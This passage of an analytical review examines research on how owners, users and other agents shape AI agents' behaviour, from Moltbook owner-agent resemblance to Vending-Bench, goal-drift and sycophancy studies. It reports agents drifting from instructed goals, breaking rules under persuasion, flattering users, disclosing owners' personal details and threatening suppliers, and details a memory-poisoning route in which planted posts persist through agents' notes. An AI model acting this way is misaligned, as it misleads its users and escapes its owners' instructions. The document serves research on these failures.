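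Li also asks how far an owner's influence carries into other agents' replies. In threads started by human-influenced agents, the average length fell from 119 words in the original post to 65 in replies and 16 in replies to replies. In threads started by autonomous agents, the averages were 67, 68 and 38. Li concludes from fitted curves that human influence halves in about 0.6 steps of a conversation. But word count is a poor measure of influence. If an owner has an agent announce a new church and another agent replies "I'm joining", the idea has spread even though the reply is only two words long.

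### Do agents resemble their owners?

Another way to look for owners' influence is to compare what agents post with what their owners write elsewhere. Moltbook publicly links agents to their owners' X accounts. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these links to match 10,659 agents with their owners. It measured 43 features of the agents' and owners' writing, such as how often they mentioned cryptocurrency, how negative they were and how many capital letters they used.

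For each feature, the researchers ranked the owners and the agents separately and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For example, the correlation for writing about cryptocurrency would be 1 if the owners were in the same order as their agents, and around 0 if the rankings were unrelated. After a correction for testing many features at once, 37 of the 43 correlations were statistically significant.

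The correlations were also small, with a median of 0.067 across all 43 features and a maximum of 0.174, for capital letters. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. That share is less than half a percent for the median feature and about 3% for capital letters. The true links may be stronger, because Luo and colleagues had at most ten tweets per owner and a median of two posts per agent, and small samples of text make any resemblance harder to detect. The correlation for cryptocurrency rose from 0.166 to 0.219 when the analysis was limited to owners with ten tweets.

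Agents and owners might resemble each other simply because many people who try OpenClaw like cryptocurrency and AI. To check this, Luo and colleagues ran a permutation test. They randomly reassigned the agents to owners 10,000 times, keeping all the texts the same, and recalculated the correlations each time. If the correlations came only from interests shared across the site, they would be about as high after shuffling. The same 37 features had higher correlations in the true pairs than random pairing could plausibly produce.

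They also used a language model to turn each side's text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.288 for true pairs and 0.205 for random ones. The difference is about half the standard deviation among the true pairs, so many agents probably resemble some stranger more than they resemble their own owner. The study is good evidence that owners had some influence on their agents as a group, but it can't show where any particular post came from.

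The permutation test also can't show what caused the resemblance. Luo and colleagues write in their introduction that the owners' tweets strictly predate the agents, which would rule out influence from agent to owner. But according to their data section, they collected each owner's latest tweets as of 7 February, without excluding tweets posted after the agent was created. Although they removed the standard tweets that owners post to claim an agent, an owner could still have tweeted about the agent's posts, adopted its topics, or had it write the tweets. Repeating the analysis with only the tweets from before each agent's creation would rule out these explanations.

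A shared language could also explain some of the resemblance. The keyword lists are in English, and the researchers don't list restricting the sample to English among their steps for building it. If an owner and an agent both write in Chinese, both will score near zero on most topics, moral values and emotions, so they will appear alike on many features. In that case, the owner has influenced the agent only by speaking to it in Chinese.

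### Did some owners write the posts themselves?

If a person posts directly through an agent's account, the account will resemble its owner. Luo and colleagues call such accounts puppets and tried removing them in two ways. They first removed 942 agents that met at least three of four criteria, such as rarely posting overnight, and 36 of the 37 correlations remained significant. They then removed the 2,142 agents with a CoV above 1.0, Li's threshold, and 32 remained significant.

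The second check has the same problems as the timing method, and most of the agents had too few posts to be tested. Luo and colleagues needed at least three posts to calculate a CoV, and only 4,197 of their 10,659 agents had that many. Just over half of those exceeded the threshold, which left 8,517 agents, about three quarters of them untested. The first check also required three posts.

A comparison among the agents with enough posts is more informative. The researchers split these agents into two halves by how regular their timing was, and found significant correlations for 26 features in the more regular half and 32 in the less regular half. If irregular timing indicates puppets or direct prompts at all, they may account for part of the resemblance. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because so many correlations remain in the more regular half.

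Luo and colleagues also note that posts appeared almost evenly around the clock, as they would expect from machines, with 26.9% posted between midnight and 8 am US Eastern time. This is weak evidence about individual agents, because people in Asia and Europe are awake during many of those hours.

### Instructions or accumulated memory?

Owners who never post themselves can still affect their agents through the files they write or everyday conversations that the agents remember. Luo and colleagues think accumulated interaction fits their evidence best, though they call their conclusion "one of consistency, not proof".

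The argument that owners' instructions didn't cause the resemblance is based partly on agents without a public profile text. The reasoning is that if instructions were the cause, the resemblance should be weak among agents that nobody had configured. About half the agents had no profile text, and 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant among them. But the agent writes this text when it registers with Moltbook, and an agent with an empty profile can still have a long and detailed SOUL.md, which outsiders can't see.

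Luo and colleagues also point out that pairs that were alike in one respect, such as style, tended to be alike in others, such as emotional tone. They would not expect this if each owner had configured only a few separate traits. But an owner who describes the desired agent in a page of SOUL.md could convey favourite topics, opinions and tone together. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and the effect of SOUL.md on style in Wilson and colleagues' experiment makes it a serious possibility.

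Suppose two owners both trade cryptocurrency and write short, angry messages. One writes this into SOUL.md on the first day. The other keeps the default file but chats with the agent for two months while it takes notes. Both agents may end up posting short, angry messages about cryptocurrency. The first owner's influence is in the standing instructions $S$, and the second's is in the memory $M_t$. Luo and colleagues observed only the agents' behaviour $b_t$ and the owners' tweets, which would be the same in both cases. An agent's memory may also contain things it read in the feed during scheduled checks, so finding a topic there would not prove that the owner brought it up.

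The agents' posts about their owners are more direct evidence that private material reached the site. Luo and colleagues used a language model to classify posts and found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed personal information about their owners at least once, most often about the owners' work. They checked 376 of the flagged posts by hand and found that 12% were false alarms. One agent described giving its owner a daily report at 06:25 that covered the weather for the children and the ranking of the owner's ski-tracking app. A model is unlikely to produce such details from its general training unless it makes them up, which the researchers could not always rule out. The details could have come from SOUL.md, a conversation or a file on the owner's computer. Moltbook suggested that agents share how they had helped their humans, which may have prompted some of the disclosures.

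If remembered conversations cause the resemblance, an agent should become more like its owner over months of use. Comparing older agents with newer ones could help test this. OpenClaw had existed since November 2025, so some agents already had a history when they joined Moltbook, while others were new. The date on a Moltbook profile doesn't show how old the agent is, so researchers would have to ask the owners. They would also need dated copies of SOUL.md, because the owner may also have edited the agent's instructions over those months.

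## Do agents change when no people are talking to them?

A Moltbook agent that has run for months may differ from a new one even if its owner has hardly spoken to it, because it also reads its own notes and repeats its habits. To show that people changed an agent, researchers have to compare it with what it would have become without people's influence.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a new shop agent grants 30% of a fixed set of test requests for discounts. After a month with customers, it grants 60%. It would be tempting to blame the customers for all 30 points. But if an identical copy spends the same month without any messages from customers and ends up granting 50%, the customers account for only 10 of them:

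$$(60 - 30) - (50 - 30) = 10$$

Anthropic does not describe such a copy of Claudius. The available evidence comes from nights when the customers were asleep, from models talking to themselves, and from simulations.

### Two shop agents at night

In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave two agents, Claudius and its "CEO", Seymour Cash, their own Slack channel to discuss business. Some mornings, staff found that the two had been chatting all night. In one exchange, Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of progress from $0 to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents" and declared "eternal transcendence". Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement and mentioned 27 notes recording the journey.

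No customer took part, so customers can't have been the immediate cause. The operators had more influence, because they had created the channel and required Claudius to report to Cash through it. If each agent answers every message from the other, the conversation has no natural end. Anthropic eventually stopped the spiritual rambling with firmer prompts.

The agents' overnight conversations could also have changed how the shopkeeper behaved with customers during the day, if the 27 notes existed and the agents read them later. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened.

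### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic had seen something similar earlier, when it connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document about the models' safety and behaviour, reports that in 90–100% of these conversations the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity. Some ended in emojis or empty messages. In a sample of 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared in every one, an average of about 96 times per conversation.

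Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to move towards from different starting points. The company says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way. Anthropic's Kyle Fish, who set up the experiments, recalls in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations followed the same course.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the pattern to an AI model repeatedly copying a picture, each time from its last copy. A slight bias that nobody would notice in one copy can dominate after many. Two copies of Claude share the same biases, so each may strengthen the other's. A customer asking for a bag of crisps would probably interrupt this. If so, people can also influence an agent by preventing drift that would otherwise happen.

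Conversation length mattered a great deal. When the copies of Opus 4 could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before they reached the spiritual stage. The shop agents talked for almost 13 hours. Having a job doesn't fully prevent the pattern. In automated safety tests that gave Opus 4 a task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions.

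Other models behave differently, so a baseline from one model can't be reused for its successor. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which presents later data from Anthropic, covers 200 conversations for each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations, and for Opus 4, in about 35%. (The figure for Opus 4 is lower than in the system card, probably because it counts only the main topic of each conversation.) Opus 4.6 most often discussed performativity, and Haiku 4.5 most often discussed the conversation itself. Claudius ran on Sonnet 4 for part of the second phase, so the overnight messages may have come from a model especially prone to such conversations.

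### Agents with no task

A single agent left alone doesn't necessarily turn spiritual. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) ran six models three times each, with a memory that lasted through the run. Each run had ten cycles, and each cycle began with the agent's own message from the previous one. The prompt told the agents they had no external task and could do what they wanted.

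Seven of the 18 agents set themselves projects, four ran experiments on their own behaviour, and seven explored philosophical questions about their own nature. For example, an agent running OpenAI's o3 reviewed what it knew about ant colonies, invented an algorithm based on them, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. All the GPT-5 and o3 agents chose projects, and all the Claude Opus 4.1 agents chose philosophy. But xAI's Grok 4 did something different in each of its three runs, even though Szeider had set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to zero. Someone who observed only one Grok agent could easily have mistaken a chance result for the model's usual behaviour.

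The agents still had some contact with a person. They could write to the operator, who replied only when they did. The Claude Sonnet 4 agents sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, and the o3 agents 0.7. Before one Gemini agent began studying its own predictability, it asked the operator about its purpose and learned that it was there to explore freely. The operator also approved the agent's definition of "emergence", its first topic. The system prompt described the agents as "designed for continuous exploration". Szeider could test the effect of the replies by running the same agents without the tool for contacting the operator.

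### A vending machine without hagglers

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), Andon Labs' simulated business, is closer to the shops. It gave agents $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The agents set prices and emailed suppliers, and another model wrote the suppliers' replies. The customers never spoke, so they could not ask for discounts or unusual products. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products.

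Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and the agent saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its notes. The paper reports five runs per model, including these:

| Model | Average final worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day the context window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
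| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The best model sold 1,560 items on average but none in its worst run. Because runs of the same simulation can vary this much, comparing a shop that did badly with customers to a simulated one that did well would give very weak evidence that the customers caused the difference.

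Many of the breakdowns started with a small mistake. The agent treated an order as delivered on the morning of the expected date, although the goods came later that day. When it then failed to stock the machine, it tried to solve a problem that didn't exist instead of waiting. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, saw that the $2 fee was still being charged, and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave it one second to pay. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent also gave up, but later noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

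These episodes resemble Claudius's invented conversation with Sarah, but they happened without anyone teasing or contradicting the agent, so they make it more plausible that Claudius's confusion could have started by itself. However, whenever an agent stopped using its tools, the simulation automatically sent it the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." After several of these reminders, Sonnet answered with notices that the business was now physically non-existent. The trouble had begun earlier, but the reminders may have made it worse. Researchers could measure their effect by letting the next day start without a reminder in some copies of the run.

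### Was the context window to blame?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that the growing amount of text an agent has to read can't fully explain why it breaks down. They compared when each model's context window filled up with when its sales stopped, and the correlation across nine models was only 0.167.

The correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. Without that model, the correlation between the published averages for the other eight is about 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, which suggests its figures come from a single run. But the higher correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause breakdowns either, because a model that does little each day fills its window later and may also make its first serious mistake later.

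Other results support the conclusion better. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents that could see 60,000 tokens did worse than those that could see 10,000. Still, once the window is full, every new message pushes out an old one, and an agent that fails weeks later may have lost something it needed. The results are therefore stronger evidence against growing input as the sole cause than against forgetting.

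### Goals with and without pressure

Vending-Bench has no version with haggling customers to compare with. Experiments on goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions, do vary the pressure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. Some agents had to maximise profits and others had to minimise carbon emissions. For 30 simulated quarters, emails and news articles pushed the agent towards the other goal without ordering it to change. Baseline agents received no such pressure. The researchers measured drift as

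$$GD = \phi_b - \phi_e$$

where $\phi_b$ is the share of the budget that the baseline agent put into stocks that fit its goal, and $\phi_e$ is the share for the agent under pressure. If these are 80% and 60%, drift is 0.2. Negative values count as zero. Subtracting the baseline means that a lapse the agent would have had anyway doesn't count as an effect of the emails.

With a prompt that simply stated the goal of maximising profits, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across the models. A stronger prompt, which told agents to ignore emissions completely, reduced drift considerably. But the baseline agents, which faced no pressure, all had the stronger prompt. Some of the difference between them and the agents under pressure with the weaker prompt may therefore come from the prompt. The runs with pressure and the stronger prompt give a fairer estimate of the effect of pressure.

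Agents could also drift without anyone pressuring them if they had to switch goals. In another condition, their prompt instructions were to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its new goal after only 16 quarters of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still switched almost perfectly after 64.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier quarters with meaningless text of the same length. In most cases, drift fell sharply. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies replaced. They think agents tend to copy patterns in their own earlier actions, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. If shop agents do this too, a few discounts early in the day could make later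 ones more likely even if customers push no harder.

Newer models resist pressure better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund simulation with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several of them continued in the wrong direction. All of them inherited the same run. The pressure also continued during the ten quarters that followed, so the old record and the new emails may have combined to cause this. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered from a similar start.

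### Mistakes that look like persuasion

The clearest comparison of agents with and without pressure comes from programming. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents a rule in their standing instructions and 12 requests in random order. In the version with pressure, comments in the code argued against the rule. The researchers ran each version ten times with each of three models.

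One rule required agents to leave personal data unanonymised. GPT-5 mini never broke it without pressure but broke it almost every time when the comments appealed to privacy, so the comments account for nearly all of the change in this case.

Another rule told agents to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure. Even without pressure, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke this rule more often as the session went on. The requests came in random order, so harder requests at the end don't explain the rise. The rise also doesn't show that the agents had come to value security more, because the checking program counted a violation whenever none of the supplied passwords appeared in the code, whether the agent had forgotten the rule or rejected it. A model that read the transcripts for deliberate violations didn't find a matching rise, and Saebo and colleagues suspect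 that the agents were just failing to follow the instruction.

A researcher who had run only the version with comments would have attributed these lapses to persuasion. Saebo and colleagues' "no pressure" version left out the persuasion but still included 12 requests from a simulated user, so it doesn't show what happens without conversation.

Drift doesn't have to grow forever. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that it levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service, and that reminders of the goal reduced it. In a simplified version of this idea, an agent keeps a share $r$ of its existing drift each turn and adds a fixed amount $c$:

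$$d_{t+1} = r\,d_t + c$$

Starting from zero, drift approaches $c/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 0.8 and $c$ is 2, drift reaches 6.7 after five turns and 9.9 after twenty, and never passes 10. Comparing five turns without people to twenty turns with them would suggest a human effect of 3.2 even if people had no effect, so both versions have to run for the same number of turns.

### What is left when the people go

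None of these experiments removes human influence completely:

| Set-up | What still writes to the agent | What people supplied beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius and Cash at night | The other agent | Their roles, and any traces of daytime customers |
| Two copies of Claude | The other copy | The opening prompt and the number of turns |
| Szeider's agents | The operator, if asked | A prompt that encourages exploration |
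| Vending-Bench | Simulated suppliers, sales reports and reminders | The task and the rules of the economy |
| Investment fund without pressure | Scripted market news | The goal |
| Coding without pressure | Scripted requests | The rule and the existing code |

The models also learned from human writing, which is presumably where the Sanskrit and the Buddhist themes in Claude's conversations with itself came from. Comparing two copies of one agent still works, because they have the same weights and instructions, so the comparison measures the effect of the people currently talking to the agent. But no experiment on a language model could show what the agent would have been like if nobody had ever influenced it.

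As with Grok, some instructions affect an agent's behaviour only when people are present. An agent told to keep customers happy may run a shop well when it has no customers but give everything away when it is busy.

Simulated people and other agents are harder to classify. A supplier whose emails are written by GPT-4o may bargain much as a person would, since the model learned from human writing. An agent that gives in to such a supplier has changed without messages from people, but still under social pressure.

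### Can a simulation stand in for an empty shop?

Vending-Bench shows that agents can lose money, misread their situation and threaten suppliers even when no customers haggle with them, so Claudius's failures of that kind shouldn't all be blamed on its customers. But researchers can't isolate the customers' effect by subtracting the simulated results from the real ones, because the 2025 simulation used different models, tools and instructions. It also measured net worth, which doesn't show whether an agent lost money through generosity or forgotten orders. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that, in business simulations more generally, final outcomes reveal little about why agents fail.

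Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in 2025, is more realistic than the earlier version but less suitable for showing how agents behave without pressure from others. It lasts a full simulated year and adds delays and adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent that performs badly may therefore have given in to a supplier. The scores also don't translate directly to real businesses. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the benchmark in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 led in 2026. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that a Gemini model lost $6,000 running Andon Labs' Stockholm café before a GPT model replaced it.

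A closer substitute would be a simulated agent with the shop's own model, instructions, tools and starting notes, whose customers buy things as usual but never talk to it. Since none of them would ask for a discount, researchers would have to give this agent and the real shop's agent the same test requests at the end. Andon Labs has started making "digital clones", which copy a real deployment into a simulation, so much of this is already possible.

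The agent may still behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation, which ZenML lists as a limit of such tests. It would also receive neither pressure nor corrections from people, so comparing it with the real agent would show only the net effect of pressure and corrections together.

Researchers could check the simulation by adding simulated customers who make the same requests that real customers made. If the agent granted about as many requests as Claudius did, and similar kinds, its behaviour without those customers would be a more believable estimate of how Claudius would have behaved in the missing month. If it refused nearly all of them, the simulation would be leaving out something that mattered in the shop.

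## How long does a user's influence last?

Comparing a shop agent with an identical copy that never met a customer would show how much the customers had changed it by the end of the month. It would not show when each change began or how quickly it wore off. For that, researchers would have to compare the two agents several times. Suppose that $k$ sessions after one customer argues for lower prices, the agent that heard the argument grants a share $r_k$ of a fixed set of requests for discounts, and the copy that didn't hear it grants a share $s_k$. The customer's effect at that point is

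$$E_k = r_k - s_k$$

In an invented example, a customer argues with an agent but not with its copy. The agent grants 60% of requests right after the argument and 45% a week later, while the copy grants 40% both times. The customer's effect has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 5. Most available experiments measure such an effect only once, often while the other party's words are still in the agent's context window.

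### Within a single conversation

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied which user messages move a model away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They used three models whose weights anyone can download (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), because they needed the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged its activations across them. They subtracted this average from the model's activations when it behaved normally, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual state.

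Other models then played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being tested stayed close to their usual character when users wanted help with code or writing, but moved much further from it when users talked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI could be self-aware. Requests for checklists, edits and practical instructions kept the models in character, while emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice moved them out of it.

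The latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, changing the subject could end much of a user's influence on the model's character within one turn.

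But the latest message also reflects earlier ones. The twelfth message in a conversation about grief is probably about grief, and its tone partly depends on how the model answered the eleventh. The analysis also pooled all four subjects, so distinguishing a coding question from a confession could be enough to predict a good deal. A stricter test would put the same message at the end of very different conversations and check whether the replies differed.

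One of the paper's case studies illustrates how an early message loses influence. The first message told Qwen to play a broker who helps people with insider trading, and Qwen began giving unethical advice. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activations gradually returned to their usual range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, even though the opening instruction was still in the context window. It's unclear how much the ordinary questions contributed, because Qwen might have refused the passport question more often than the trading questions from the start.

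A shift along the axis doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. When the researchers had models play different characters and then asked them harmful questions, characters further from the usual state tended to give more harmful answers, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the usual state, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

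Lu and colleagues also replayed some conversations with the same user messages while preventing the model's activations from moving too far from their usual range. In one of the original conversations, the user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience, and Qwen called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In the replay, Qwen was much more cautious. So the user's messages weren't enough to produce the flattery without the shift in activations.

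### Changing an answer and changing an action

A user who wins an argument with an agent may change only what it says. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models 60 questions about moral dilemmas and safety, had another model argue with them for ten rounds, and then asked the same questions again. To check whether actions changed too, they gave the models tasks in which each available action implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant implies support for veganism. A separate model judged which position each action reflected.

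The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched sides. In the debates, both models argued freely. In the persuasion runs shown here, one model tried to convince the other by presenting relevant facts.

| Model | Stated answer, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated answer, after persuasion | Action, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
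| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 37.8% | 25.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 24.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-5 changed its stated answers more often than its actions, while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often. Someone who only interviewed the agents would therefore overestimate the argument's effect on GPT-5's actions and underestimate its effect on Claude's. Both models' stated answers mostly changed within the first few rounds, but their actions kept changing as the exchange grew longer, so an agent's conduct may continue to shift after its opinion seems to have settled.

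Models can also change without anyone arguing with them. Geng and colleagues had models answer 51 political survey questions before and after reading up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers. When it researched the same subjects itself, and saw mostly short excerpts and summaries, it changed 10.8%.

Its actions changed about as often in both cases, 23.3% of the time after reading and 24.7% after research. For GPT-5, the figures were 10.1% and 9.9%. If the texts had caused most of these changes, the long readings should probably have had a larger effect on actions, as they did on stated answers. Many of the changes may be due to chance, since a model can pick a different tool on a second try even if nothing has happened in between. Asking twice with an irrelevant text of the same length in between would show how many. Chance may also account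 for some of the changes in actions in the table above.

It may also be hard to find the passage that changed a model's answer. In a smaller test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its stated answers, and it still changed 90% after the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey topic. The rates for progressive texts varied more. A text as a whole may therefore have an effect that a researcher can't trace to any one sentence in the agent's context window.

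None of these results show how long the changes last. Geng and colleagues asked their questions straight after the argument or the reading, while all the text was still in the context window. They left persistence to future studies. The persuaders were also models, whereas people may be less patient over ten rounds, or better at finding an argument that works.

### The full conversation or a profile of the user?

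A product can remember its users by keeping their old messages in the context window, or by condensing the messages into a profile and loading that instead. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared the two methods using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI model. They sent an average of 90 messages each, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens long.

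The researchers then took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. They rewrote them as questions that a student might plausibly ask, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" Five models answered each question in four conditions:

- with no earlier text
- after made-up chats about unrelated facts and writing tasks, as long as a student's conversation
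- after a student's actual conversation
- with a memory profile that a model had distilled from that conversation

An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o made these judgements. In a check, it agreed with the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no earlier text | Change with the conversation | Change with the memory profile |
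|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro would side with the user in roughly three quarters of conflicts where other people had found the user at fault.

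Some of the students' messages were two weeks old by the time of the test, but their influence in the third condition was still an immediate effect, because the model could read all of them in its context window. Only the profile carried over influence from messages the model could no longer read, and for three of the models it had a much larger effect than the full conversation. An old message can therefore influence an agent more after the agent has condensed it and dropped the original.

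The made-up chats contained nothing about the students but still increased sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini, 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 15 for Llama. If any long text has this effect, the students' own words account for only about 3 points of Gemini's 12-point increase, 10 of Llama's 25, and none of GPT 4.1 Mini's 4. Llama's figures are less reliable because the researchers had to exclude many conversations after which it produced gibberish.

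The profiles had no similar control. They also came with a prompt that told the model to personalise its answers, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information the model has about the user. This fits the finding that how accurately a model could describe a student's personality made no significant difference to how often it took the student's side. The prompt belongs to $S$ and the profile to $M_t$. Researchers could separate their effects by testing the prompt alone, the profile alone, both and neither. They could also give the model another student's profile. If it agreed with the user just as often, the increase would have little to do with what the user had said.

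Information about the person did sometimes affect how models explained political topics. The students rated how closely explanations of policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, matched their own views. Having the student's conversation in the context window made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's views very accurately from the conversation, the match was a quarter to half a point better on a four-point scale than when it could infer nothing. This test covered only two models and did not include memory profiles.

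### Four weeks with a chatbot that remembers

Hwang and colleagues had 110 people talk to a chatbot once a week for four weeks. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's design and analyses its 386 transcripts. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 with a minimal system prompt and kept its memory between sessions.

Chu and colleagues used a language model to sort each user message into one of five types, such as distress about outside events, inner distress or a request for help. It sorted the chatbot's replies into seven types, such as advice, emotional validation or a follow-up question. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that the chatbot gives a reply of type $a$ to a message of type $s$. This method infers the preferences that would best explain observed choices.

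As with the discounts at Anthropic's shop, a simple count of questions could fall just because people raised their distress less often. Estimating these probabilities avoids this problem. Chu and colleagues found that, over the four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions. When the distress was internal, it also became more likely to set boundaries or refer users to outside help, and less likely to challenge what they said.

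The chatbot's memory could explain the drop in questions. If a user described a quarrel with her sister in the first week, the chatbot doesn't need to ask what is wrong when she mentions it again in the fourth. But users may also have learned to give more detail without being asked, which would leave less to ask about even without memory. The later weeks may also cover a slightly different group, because there are fewer transcripts than the 440 that 110 people would have produced by attending every week.

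The researchers compared the weeks, which can't separate these explanations. A new study could separate them by clearing the chatbot's memory every week for a randomly chosen half of the participants. If questions declined just as much in that half, the users would be the more likely cause.

The drop in questions is better supported than the increase in boundary-setting and referrals. Two of the researchers checked the language model's labels and found that it had detected 80% of the follow-up questions, but only about a third of the replies that set boundaries, pushed back or referred users elsewhere.

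### Influence from posts the owner never saw

The students and the chatbot users knew they were talking to the model, but an agent's memory can also pick up claims from people who have never contacted it. By default, OpenClaw runs an agent's scheduled background checks of email or social networks, called heartbeats, in the same session as the agent's conversation with its owner.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, traced what can happen next. They built an isolated replica of Moltbook, so that they could control what the agents read without misleading anyone's real agent. They then planted false claims about software security, financial decisions and academic references among the posts. The influence reaches later behaviour in four steps:

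1. The agent reads the posts during a background check. The false claims look like ordinary information and contain no commands to the agent.
2. The posts enter the context window that the agent also uses to talk to its owner, although the owner's chat screen doesn't show them. The claims misled the agent in up to 61% of cases when it dealt with a related request in the same session.
3. The agent saves notes about the session, as it routinely does. The false claims ended up in its long-term memory in up to 91% of cases.
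4. A new session begins without the original posts. The agent still has its notes, and the claims influenced its behaviour in up to 76% of cases.

These are the highest rates the researchers found, so typical rates are lower. The figures also can't simply be multiplied to get an overall risk. If the 76% applied only to agents that had saved the claim, at most $0.91 \times 0.76$, or about 69%, of all exposed agents would be affected later. If it covered all exposed agents, the maximum would be 76%. The highest rates may also come from different versions of the experiment.

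Still, the highest rate in a later session exceeds the highest rate in the original one. This may be because notes can lose the source of a claim, much as the Village agents' notes lost their doubts. For example, if a stranger recommends a certain version of a program, the agent may record only that this version is the best. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering", and argue that it also makes the owner more likely to trust the advice, since the advice appears to be the agent's own knowledge.

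The strongest short-term factor was the impression that many others agreed with a claim. Votes and approving comments help create that impression, so an audience can influence an agent without writing to it. On Moltbook, though, the votes come from other agents, whether or not their owners prompted them.

The researchers also tested more realistic conditions, in which the agent found the false claims among many harmless posts and OpenClaw trimmed older text from the context window. Some of the claims still reached later sessions. The experiments used the version of OpenClaw from 24 January 2026. A fix proposed in February would have removed uneventful background checks from the session's record, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the checks would still share a context window with the owner's conversation.

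An investigator who read only the owner's chat with such an agent would see that its recommendation had changed but find no message explaining why. They could easily mistake this for the agent's own change. To find the cause, they would need a record of what the agent had read during its background checks and the date of each note.

### Twenty researchers and six live agents

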